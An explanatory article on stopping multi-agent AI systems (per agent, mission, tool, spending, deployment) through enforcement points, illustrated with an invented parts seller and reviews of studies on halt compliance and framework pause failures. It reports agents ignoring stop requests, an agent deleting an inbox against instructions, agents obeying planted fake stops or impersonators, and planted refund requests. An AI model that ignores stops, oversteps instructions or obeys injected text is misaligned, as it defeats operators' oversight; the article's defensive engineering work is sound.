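# Stop mechanisms for multi-agent AI systems: stopping an agent, a mission, a tool, communication, spending, deployment or the whole system

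## What it means to stop a system of many agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that divide work among themselves and act in the outside world, such as by answering customers, paying bills and changing software. A stop mechanism is a control that prevents the system, or a specified part of it, from having further effects, whatever the programs being stopped decide.

The single "kill switch" that people mostly picture in public debate does not exist, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, because strong AI systems run across many computers at once. A switch that did stop everything could also do damage, since critical services may depend on the AI, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions. The article also raises the open question of who may use the switch, the software vendor or the customer's head of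 IT. Most faults affect only a small part of the system. When one agent issues wrong refunds, or the company pays one supplier twice, the person on duty wants to halt that activity and leave the rest running.

### Agents, missions and effects

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, passes information to it and carries out the actions requested in its output. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all code and configuration outside the model. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the AI company Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, the harness is a loop that calls the model, sends each requested action to the right infrastructure and logs what happened. A tool is any outside service or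 function that an agent can call through the harness, such as a payment interface or a database.

This division between the model and the software that carries out its requests makes stopping possible. As the legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a model that "sends an e-mail" only emits a request. The e-mail leaves when the program that holds the mail account executes the request. This program is conventional software, so someone can halt it by revoking a credential (the password or digital key that opens a service), closing an account or cutting a connection. A model's objections to its own shutdown have no effect unless a program acts on them.

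In a larger system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the work and hands the pieces to sub-agents. The number of sub-agents can change during a run. For example, the orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates each one while the system runs and gives it an instruction, some working context, a set of tools and a model. *RocketSmith* (2026) describes a sub-agent as a child instance with its own context (the text its model works from), whose final answer comes back to the parent as a summary. These features make the work harder to stop, because a list of agents may soon be out of date and the parent's own record may hold little of what its sub-agents did.

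It therefore helps to define a unit larger than the agent. A mission is one assigned piece of work, with all the agents, sub-agents and queued jobs that serve it. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a message, a payment or altered data. Every effect has a commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw it. For example, a stop can prevent a payment that is still in the company's queue, but once the bank has accepted the payment, the company can only ask for its money back.

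### An example company

In their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe scenarios in which agents sort support tickets, handle procurement payments and install software patches. Tarnside, an invented online seller of bicycle parts, uses ten agents for similar work across three missions.

| Mission | Agents | Shared tools in use | Work waiting in queues |
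|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Support orchestrator, reply agent, order-lookup agent, refund agent | E-mail, payment, code (for bug reports) | Follow-up e-mails for the next morning |
| Invoice payment | Invoice orchestrator, matching agent, payment agent | E-mail, payment | Supplier payments for the 16:00 batch |
| Software maintenance | Maintenance orchestrator, patch agent, test agent | Code, e-mail | Nightly test runs, changes awaiting release |

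Refunds go to the bank at once, so their commit point comes within seconds. Supplier payments wait for a daily batch, which gives Tarnside up to a day to catch a mistake and stop the payment, whether or not it chose the batch for that reason.

A release pipeline, which is ordinary software, moves approved changes from the code tool to the live web shop. It also deploys new versions of the agents. All ten harnesses run on one rented cloud server and call the same model, which an outside provider operates. The payment queue is a separate service.

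### Seven scopes

The scope of a stop is the part of the system it covers. An enforcement point is a component outside the agent that carries out the stop, such as a gateway (a checkpoint that every tool call must pass through) or the service that issues credentials.

| Scope | What it halts at Tarnside | What keeps running | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (the refund agent) | Every new tool call by that agent | The nine other agents; anything the refund agent has already launched or delegated | Credential service, by withdrawing that agent's identity |
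| One mission (invoice payment) | Its three agents, their sub-agents and the payments queued for 16:00 | Support and maintenance, including refunds | Job queue and credential service, if every job and credential carries a mission label |
| One tool (payment) | New supplier payments and new refunds | Reading, matching, e-mailing and coding in all three missions | Payment gateway |
| Communication | E-mail to outsiders and messages between agents | Work on information the agents already hold, including payments | Mail gateway, internal message service, write access to shared files |
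| Spending | Refunds, supplier payments, and cloud or model charges above a set budget | Work within the budget; bills for past use | Payment gateway, plus limits at the bank, cloud firm and model provider |
| Deployment | New releases to the shop and new agent versions | The versions already live, faults included; the writing and testing of patches | Release pipeline |
| Everything (global) | All agents, queued jobs and releases | The live shop; payments and messages past their commit points | All of these points together |

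Some of these scopes nest. The refund agent is part of the support mission, which is part of the whole system. Some products offer only nested scopes. The "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios.

Tool, communication, spending and deployment stops don't fit on the ladder. Stopping the payment tool blocks refunds in one mission and supplier payments in another, but most of both missions can continue. Stopping the invoice mission ends its use of two tools, but the support agents can still use both. Neither stop contains the other, though both block supplier payments. A single refund falls under five of the seven scopes (its agent, its mission, the payment tool, spending and the whole system). A spending stop can reach furthest because every call to the model costs money, so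 a limit of zero would halt all ten agents even if nobody pressed the global stop.

A larger stop is not always safer than a smaller one. Suppose a bug in the payment gateway sends every payment order twice. Stopping the whole invoice mission would still leave the refund agent paying customers double through the same gateway. The fault is in the tool, so only a stop that covers the tool will prevent the duplicate payments.

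### Six places to halt, none sufficient

A stop's scope is the set of actions it covers, which is separate from where in the system someone applies it. Perez lists six places where a running agentic system can be halted: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. He argues that a halt at any one of them is partial. For example, suppose that at 15:30 the payment agent at Tarnside starts queueing duplicate invoices.

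If the model provider blocks further output, the agent can't make new requests, but the duplicates already in the queue still go out at 16:00. If Tarnside cuts the payment agent's access to the payment tool, the harness may retry, or the orchestrator may give the same task to another agent that still has access. Shutting down the agents' server halts all three missions but not the queue, which runs elsewhere. The program can also start again on another machine. Anthropic's design does this deliberately. When a harness fails, a new one boots, reads the log and resumes from the last event. This is excellent for reliability, but it means that killing the process only interrupts the work unless the stop also covers whatever restarts it.

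Tarnside has little control over the remaining sites. The provider controls the model's servers, and stopping them would cut off its other customers while Tarnside's harnesses carried on with tool calls already issued. Chip makers or regulators control the processors. A utility or data centre controls the power, and cutting it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. A halt at any site cannot recall a delivered e-mail or an accepted payment, which Perez calls the blind spot of stop.

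Perez says his list is not exhaustive. In a footnote he adds the channel through which agents communicate, after an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared software repository. His article is mainly a survey of the law, and the list is a schematic rather than an engineering specification, but it explains the right-hand column of the table of scopes. A company can tell the refund agent from the reply agent at the tool interfaces and the agents' own server, which it is also likely to control, but nobody can do so at the power supply.

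*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article on test environments, points out that halting the agent itself also falls short because the agent may already have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent could even start a new task, if a program is configured to run one when the agent's regular signal stops. Lu proposes coordinated shutdown, in which the environment records everything each agent starts and the agents cannot alter the records. A controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping the agent, it disables the task that the loss of signal would trigger. A separate verifier then checks what is still running. If the records have gaps, the people doing the stopping can't identify the affected work and may have to halt unrelated tasks as well.

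### Asking and enforcing

Many "stop" and "cancel" commands are only requests. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents call tools, a server that receives a cancel message should stop working on the request, but it may ignore the message if the request cannot be cancelled (Model Context Protocol). The work may also have finished before the cancellation arrives (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent Client Protocol, which links agents to code editors, has similar rules. A receiver that doesn't cancel sends its normal response.

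These rules are reasonable for saving effort on answers nobody is waiting for, but they can't be relied on to halt a payment, because the outcome depends on the receiver. A message asking an agent to stop has the same weakness, and the agent can also obey such a message when it shouldn't. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

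An enforced stop works at a point that the agent cannot alter and that holds something the action requires. Anthropic's service keeps the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the environment where the agent's code runs. The agent calls a proxy, which fetches the credential and makes the outside call, and the harness never receives the credential. Anthropic describes this arrangement as protection against credential theft, not as a stop, but the proxy could also enforce one. If it rejects payment calls, the model cannot override the rejection through its output.

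A stop reliably prevents an effect only if every path to that effect passes through an enforcement point, a condition called complete mediation. If Tarnside's payment agent also has a browser and a login for the bank's website, a stop at the payment gateway leaves it able to make payments through the website, even if the operator's screen shows "payments stopped".

### Cut, run down or hold

Machine builders have long had to decide both whether and how a machine should stop. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, and the manual for a JVL motor reproduces their wording from the European edition. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that move, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the control system brings the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled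 but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the same three for the company's robots.

An agent's ability to cause effects depends on valid credentials and an open connection to its tools, which correspond to the power that drives a machine's motors.

An immediate cut revokes the payment agent's credential in the middle of a task. It is fast and doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it can leave work half done. For example, the bank may have accepted a payment while Tarnside's books still list the invoice as unpaid, so whoever restarts the mission pays it again. An orderly run-down finishes or cancels the current payment, updates the books, and then revokes the credential. It needs a deadline that revokes the credential even if this work is unfinished. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection.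 In a hold, the agent waits but keeps its credentials and its place in the work.

According to wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping in the event of danger, while category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. The same reasoning seems to apply to agents. A machine with its power on stays still only if its control system works properly, and an agent on hold with live credentials is harmless only as long as its harness enforces the hold. A hold is fine while someone updates the list of approved suppliers, but not when someone suspects the agent.

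Even when there is danger, an immediate cut can be the wrong choice. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process kept under control. Lu adds that if an agent's service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. A gradual run-down has its own risk, because it gives a suspect agent more time to act. One way to avoid this is to cut the agent at once and leave the cleanup to conventional software. At Tarnside, the payment queue would then reconcile the books instead of the payment agent.

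Machines also keep moving for a while after the power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* includes a warning to keep people out of the zone of operation until the machine has run down. Similarly, a tool call sent a second before an agent's credential is revoked can still take effect. Operators should expect a few late effects and check for them before treating the system as stopped.

### How stops combine

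With seven scopes that overlap, several stops will sometimes be active at once, and different people will have triggered them. One rule keeps this manageable: an action goes ahead only if no stop that covers it is active. In symbols, for an action $a$ and the set of stops $S$,

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{there is no } s \in S \text{ such that } s \text{ is active and } a \in \text{scope}(s).$$

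Lifting one stop leaves all other stops in place. Suppose that at 15:30 an accounts clerk sees duplicate payments and stops the payment tool. At 15:40 the head of support, unaware of this, stops the refund agent because it is refunding the wrong customers. At 15:55 an engineer repairs the gateway and clears the duplicates from the queue, and the clerk lifts the tool stop. The supplier payments go out at 16:00, but the refund agent stays stopped because the second stop is still active. If Tarnside had kept a single "paused" flag for refunds, the clerk would also have restarted the refund agent, which the head of support had stopped for good reason.

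Under this rule, no approval, priority or deadline outweighs a stop. ISO 13850, the machine safety standard for emergency stops, has a similar rule that the stop function "shall override all other functions" (quoted in Perez).

The check has to come immediately before the commit point. A payment that passed the check at 14:00 and waits for the 16:00 batch must pass it again at 16:00. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, the agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions, so sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check for each request stay open. A stop that takes effect only at the next login would fail in the same way.

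Taken literally, the rule can also block repairs. If the payment stop covers every call to the payment tool, it also blocks the call that cancels a queued payment, so the clerk who pressed it can no longer remove the duplicates. The stop should block only new payments and still allow cancellations.

If the service that keeps the list of active stops is down, the gateway cannot check which ones apply. The cautious default is to treat the stop as active, although an outage of the list then halts the payments too. Perez notes that process plants often have a similar default, moving towards their safe state when they lose power or a signal. Credentials that expire unless someone renews them, which a security specialist recommends in IT Brew's article, work the same way but more slowly, because an agent that nobody can reach loses its access when they expire.

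## Stopping one agent: an experiment with halt messages

The simplest way to stop a single agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often this works when the agent is mid-task.

### The health check

Munirathinam asked each agent to run a routine health check on a server. The agent had to report disk usage, memory, system load and the busiest programs, using a single tool that ran commands over SSH (a standard protocol for remote connections). This takes about four commands, none of which changes anything on the server. After the first or second command, the agent received a halt message with instructions for any automated agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and why it had stopped, and hand control back to its operator.

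In 20 runs, the halt message appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could realistically place it. In another 20, it appeared in the prompt, as a message in the conversation from which the agent takes its instructions. A control group of 20 runs had no halt message, and all 20 finished the task. The agents were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Munirathinam then repeated the command-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

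| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that mentioned the halt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (repeat) | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

None of the first 40 runs stopped. After the halt, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which is roughly the rest of the health check. When the halt was in the prompt, they tended to finish the work and only then mention that someone had asked them to stop. Munirathinam counts a mention as a sign that the agent noticed the halt, which is a reasonable proxy, though an agent could have noticed the halt without reporting it.

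Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs, even though the halt message was in the tool output, which the OpenAI models seemed to overlook. It completed all ten of its control runs, so a tendency to finish early doesn't explain the stops. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

GPT-4o-mini does react to such messages at other times. It withdrew in all 20 runs when a similar notice at login barred automated access, and four models together withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. Munirathinam attributes this to the agent having no unfinished work at login to compete with the notice.

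Munirathinam also built an enforced version, in which an interceptor in the harness scans every tool result for the halt marker and, when it finds one, ends the agent's loop before the model can continue. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped 120 of 120 runs, and it never fired in 60 runs without a halt. When the same models received the halt without an interceptor, 28 of 120 runs stopped (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

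As Munirathinam says, the result of 120 out of 120 follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the software ran without faults on six models' tool calls. The interceptor also reacts to text, and a hostile server could send the same text. When an operator triggers the stop, it seems safer for the harness to check a protected list of active stops than to search the text the agent reads for a marker.

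The study has other limits. It has a single author, the halt runs used one server, and most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, though the interceptor test included the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The task was short and harmless, so an agent that ran two more read-only commands and then reported the halt may only have been wrapping up, but the measure counts that as a failure to stop. For Tarnside's refund agent, the reason would matter little because two more refunds would have been paid either way.

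### Newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one at a sampled point, inserted one of six stop requests and noted how the model responded. The agent could ask the harness to check a digital signature, which proved that the request came from the trusted operator. Two sets of recordings came from standard benchmarks and one from real developers' sessions.

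The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the developer sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.

These rates are far better than 0 stops in 40 runs, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Biyani and colleagues told the agents in advance who the trusted operator was and gave them a defined way to stop, whereas Munirathinam's halt came unannounced. When Biyani and colleagues removed the trusted operator and the signature check, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5, though these runs also sampled fewer points in each recording. In about three quarters of the failures across both benchmarks, the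 agent carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

A model that readily obeys genuine stop requests can also obey fake ones. Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files and database results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop for only 4% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. Qwen ignored all 32 fakes but also nearly half of the genuine requests. A signature helps with both problems because it gives the agent a reason to trust genuine requests and doubt fake ones.

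A model's age and maker don't reliably predict whether it will stop when asked. In a smaller test of 19 models, which used a plain, unsigned request to stop, results varied even among Anthropic's models: Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of 50 coding tasks, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 stopped every time. Anyone relying on stop requests has to test the exact model, and test it again after an upgrade.

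Small failure rates also add up in a system of many agents. If each of Tarnside's ten agents independently ignored 3.6% of stop requests, the chance that at least one would carry on is

$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^{10} \approx 0.31.$$

Agents that run on the same model would probably tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but still too high for a payment system. The tests also did not measure what happens after the reply. Biyani and colleagues blocked all proposed task commands on the benchmarks, and they note that a reply of "terminate" does not prove that the process has ended for good. Other researchers have found that some models resist shutdown in experiments, which is another reason not to rely on the model to stop itself.

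### An inbox and a phone

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that she could not stop an agent by messaging it from her phone (Fortune, 2026). She had connected OpenClaw, an agent program running on her Mac mini, to her e-mail. According to Tom's Hardware, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting the inbox anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

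Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when the harness replaces older conversation with a summary to save space. These accounts all come from Yue, and they differ on whether the agent deleted the entire inbox or only tried to.

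Yue had a working way to stop the agent, but she could use it only at the keyboard. If she could have revoked its access to the mail account from her phone, she could have stopped the deletions without running to the computer.

### An enforced stop, step by step

Killing the process was enough for Yue, but in a larger system that alone can fail. One reason is automatic restart, which Anthropic's hosted service uses. Unless something records that a person stopped the agent, the supervisor (the program that restarts it) may treat the stop as a crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes automatic restart in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, which stops restarting a dead engine (the program that runs the agent's loop) only after three exits in a row. Joshi also believes, but has not tested, that a leftover crash marker can cause a restart to continue work that a person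 had stopped.

The other reason is that a second copy of the agent may hold the same credentials. Suppose Tarnside runs two copies of the refund agent at busy times and both use the same key. If Tarnside ends one process, the other can still send refunds.

An enforced stop of the refund agent therefore takes six steps:

1. Refuse new actions. The payment gateway and the other enforcement points reject every new call made under the refund agent's identity, and the harness sends no more requests to the model. Joshi notes that a harness that looks for a stop only once per step can let a tool call slip through, while a check before every tool call and model request closes this gap. The harness should also withdraw any pending request for human approval, because otherwise a late click on "Allow" can run the action after the stop.

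2. Block restart. The controller records that a person stopped this agent, in a place that the supervisor must consult before it starts anything. This step comes before the process ends, since a supervisor may react within seconds.

3. End the process, including the programs it has launched. In one mode of Crewroom, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command and the harness at once reported it as "aborted before completion". The command ran on and finished its work anyway, in three runs out of three.

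4. Revoke the agent's identity. This withdraws its credentials and any others derived from them. In the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes, a copy of the agent that presents a revoked credential meets a refusal once the revocation has reached the other party, which may take time. The step works cleanly only if each agent has its own identity. If the refund agent and the reply agent share a key, revoking it stops both.

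5. Preserve the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that nobody confuses revoking an identity with deleting it. Tarnside would mark the refund agent as suspended and keep its logs. It helps if the harness logs each action before running it, because investigators can then see which refunds were in progress and may or may not have gone through.

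6. Confirm. A separate program checks that no process is still running, that the old credentials no longer work and that nothing can restart the agent. Lu advises doing this after an urgent shutdown, so that checking doesn't delay it, and warns that a passed check covers only the conditions it examined. Before the agent runs again, someone should also review any saved instructions or memory that it will reuse.

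If every refund must go through the gateway, the first step prevents new refunds. The other steps matter if there is a path nobody knew about, or when someone lifts the block. Sub-agents and queued jobs need a broader stop.

### A request with a deadline

Tarnside could therefore skip the request to stop and cut the agent off every time. But any immediate cut can leave work half-finished, such as a refund that has been sent but not yet marked on the order. If asked to stop, a cooperative agent could update the order first, in a second or two.

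Munirathinam's message format allows for this. An agent that receives a halt may take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should then report what it did. Each message carries an identifier, so the log shows which agent received a halt and when. The agent's report is useful for cleanup, but someone should check it against the gateway's records.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and escalate from throttling and pausing to isolation and then termination. A request to stop fits among the milder steps, provided a deadline follows it.

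At Tarnside this could work as follows. At 15:40:00 the head of support stops the refund agent. The gateway refuses new refunds at once, and the harness adds a signed stop request to the agent's prompt. For the next 20 seconds the agent can only update order records. At 15:40:20, or earlier if the agent reports that it has finished, the controller carries out the remaining steps. The clock runs outside the agent, and no reply can extend it. This matters because, in the developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, 18.5% of the failures for which they classified a reason came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

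Blocking refunds from the first second keeps the grace period cheap. If the gateway could only block everything or nothing, the agent might go on sending refunds until the deadline, and the most Tarnside could lose is

$$\text{loss} \le \text{refunds per minute} \times \text{minutes of grace} \times \text{largest refund}.$$

At six refunds a minute of up to £50 each, a 20-second grace period would allow at most two refunds, costing up to £100. A two-minute grace period would cost up to £600. A company that can't block the dangerous action separately should therefore keep the grace period very short.

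The wording of the request also affects whether an agent stops. In the tests without a signature, a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process), followed by an order to terminate, failed to stop the agent in 20.6% and 31.1% of runs on the two benchmarks. A message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt failed in only 0.9% and 3.1%. Some models seem to hurry when told that their budget is running low. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A stop request should state that a person has ordered the halt and leave out anything that sounds like a deadline for finishing the job.

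If Tarnside suspects that an outsider is steering the refund agent, the grace period should be zero, and staff can correct the order records from the gateway's log.

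## Stopping a mission: what six agent frameworks do when told to pause or cancel

Stopping the refund agent leaves the rest of Tarnside's support mission running. To stop a whole mission, the operator has to stop every agent, sub-agent and queued job that serves it. Developers often leave this to an agent framework, a library for building harnesses, which may include functions to pause, cancel or time out the work. Khan (2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. In all six, at least one action took effect after a stop that should have prevented it.

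The paper is a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who also built the fix it proposes. Its main tests don't need an AI model, so others can easily repeat them.

### What a stop should guarantee

Khan tested the frameworks against four requirements:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. If the person rejects an action, it never takes effect.
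3. When the run resumes, no completed action happens again.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

A run is one execution of a workflow, so at Tarnside each run would be one mission. An action takes effect at its commit point, so an agent may prepare a payment during a pause but may not send it.

No framework formally promises all four. Khan infers them from function names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow waits. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with what operators would expect and lets the maintainers decide which are bugs.

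### Four failures

Each test was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions. An "action" was a line added to a log, so Khan could see exactly when it happened and how many times.

The most serious failure can occur when a framework runs several branches of a workflow at once, as frameworks often do to save time. In one step of Tarnside's invoice mission, one branch might ask a clerk to confirm a supplier's new bank details while another pays that supplier. The run pauses for the clerk, but only the branch that asked waits. The other branch still sends the payment, and the framework can't accept the clerk's answer until that payment completes, so even an immediate rejection would come too late.

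Resuming can also repeat actions the agent has already taken, because some frameworks run the interrupted step again from its first line. If an agent pays a supplier a £200 deposit and then, in the same step, asks a clerk to approve the balance, the agent will pay the deposit again when the clerk approves.

Cancelling may not stop work that has already started. The payment tool may be running on its own thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main part. When the clerk cancels, the main part stops and reports "cancelled", but the payment thread keeps running and sends the payment.

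Timeouts fail in much the same way. If the payment tool has a 30-second limit, the harness may report a timeout and the payment may still go through at 35 seconds. By then the orchestrator may have tried again, in which case the supplier gets paid twice.

| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after a cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
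| LangGraph (Python) | Failed | Failed | Failed for tools on a thread; passed for interruptible tools | Failed* |
| LangGraph.js | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Passed | Failed for tools on a thread | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Passed | Failed for tools on a thread; passed for interruptible tools | Failed* |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Passed | Failed for tools on a thread; passed for interruptible tools | Passed; refuses to set a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt |
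| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Failed for tools on a thread | Action took effect, and the timeout error appeared only afterwards |

*These frameworks have no timeout of their own for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the failures in the first column come from four independent designs. CrewAI lets a person review an action only after it has happened.

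The passes show that the failures are avoidable. The three frameworks that didn't repeat work save completed work and reuse it when the run resumes. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow one unsafe combination to be built. But in several frameworks, the result of pressing "cancel" depends on which kind of tool is running, which the operator can't see. The programming language also matters, since the same interruptible code stopped cleanly in Python but kept running in JavaScript.

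All of this describes releases from around mid-2026, and updates may fix some of it.

### How often models trigger the parallel failure

To check that the parallel failure wasn't an accident of hand-written tests, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request and up to three actions. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch.

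The problem can arise when a developer builds a workflow with parallel branches or when a model asks for several tool calls in one reply. Khan measured the second case on ten tasks, with 100 runs of each task per model. Each task had one consequential action, such as a refund, and two harmless lookups. GPT-4o made the risky choice of requesting the consequential action and a lookup in the same reply in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The consequential action never ran in this test, so these percentages measure risky plans, not leaks.

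The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the risky shape in 75% of runs on a clean-up task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its highest rate, 34%, on a transfer task. The rates also depended on which hosting service Khan used. Llama 3.3 70B almost never produced the shape through one service but did so in 8% of usable runs through another.

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks most likely to cause trouble. Actions leaked during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Every risky plan led to a leak. Khan acknowledges that this was almost bound to happen, because the workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 leaks therefore mainly reflect how often the models bundled their calls. If the approval had come directly before the action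 on the same branch, the action would probably have waited, as it did in all 363 cases in the random workflows.

More natural tasks produced much less of this. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup.

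But in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, GPT-4o asked for two or more such actions at once. Khan also wrote five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks to make that possible, but tasks with several actions aren't rare. On τ-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two. An attacker can also provoke this behavior. When a support ticket contained a planted request for a refund, GPT-4o requested multiple consequential actions at once in 95 of 100 runs.

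Nobody knows how often the parallel failure happens in real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, but none describes an action going ahead while a person was deciding whether to allow it. Six concern repeated work and two concern cancellation, so those failures have clearly affected real users. For a company that pays suppliers, the main reason to fix the parallel failure is the cost of one wrong payment, more than how often it happens.

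### A gate outside the framework

When branches run in parallel, a framework's designer has three options. The framework can make every consequential action in the step wait for the approval, which is slower. It can let some actions through during the pause. Or it can check each action at a point that doesn't depend on the order in which the branches run. Building that check into the frameworks would require a separate fix for each one. Khan instead built a separate program, SoundGate, that works with all of them.

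Each tool asks SoundGate for permission immediately before it acts. The request names the run and the action, for example "pay invoice 1042", and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through the following checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already gone ahead in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
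4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, let it through.

The tool has to give an action the same name each time the framework repeats a step, or SoundGate can't recognise the second deposit as a repeat. A held action can wait indefinitely, so Khan also tested a timer that rejects it after a set period. While an action is held, the agents can keep reading and planning. Their information may be out of date by the time someone decides, but any new payment they plan still has to pass the gate.

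SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In a repeat of the 1,200 live runs, no action leaked. To test whether it interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with SoundGate approving each change automatically. All 20 changes went through, with a typical delay of 1.1 ms each, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. If the gate first saves each decision to disk, so that a crash doesn't erase it, the delay is roughly 7 to 11 ms. Neither figure includes the time a person takes to decide.

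Connecting a framework to the gate also takes little code, about 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs the connection is harder. SoundGate depends on complete mediation, so a payment tool that bypasses the gate can still pay during a pause. Khan's strongest protection against this is an operating system rule that lets tools connect only to the gate. If someone forgets to connect a payment tool, it then fails with an error instead of quietly making the payment. The rule covers network traffic, but tools that write to shared files or communicate with other programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

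If the gate itself goes down, actions stop, which is the same cautious default as when the list of active stops is unavailable.

### What the formal verification covers

Khan also used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design follows stated rules in every case it allows. The proofs cover a model of SoundGate's decision logic, in which the gate never releases a rejected action, anything from a cancelled run, or the same action twice within a run. It also holds any action that needs approval until someone approves it.

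Khan tested the program itself by running it alongside the model through 12 million random operations, and found no differences. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove that the program always matches the model. A further check covered a limited set of cases in which two requests reach the program at the same moment. The whole effort uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

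The proofs don't cover the operating system, the network software or the person who gives the approvals. Most importantly, they don't show that every tool at a company like Tarnside goes through the gate before it acts. They also don't show that a held action will ever get a decision, because that depends on people.

### What Temporal prevents

Developers can instead build agents on a system designed for reliable long-running work, such as Temporal. Temporal records the results of completed steps in a journal, and after an interruption it reads those results rather than running the steps again.

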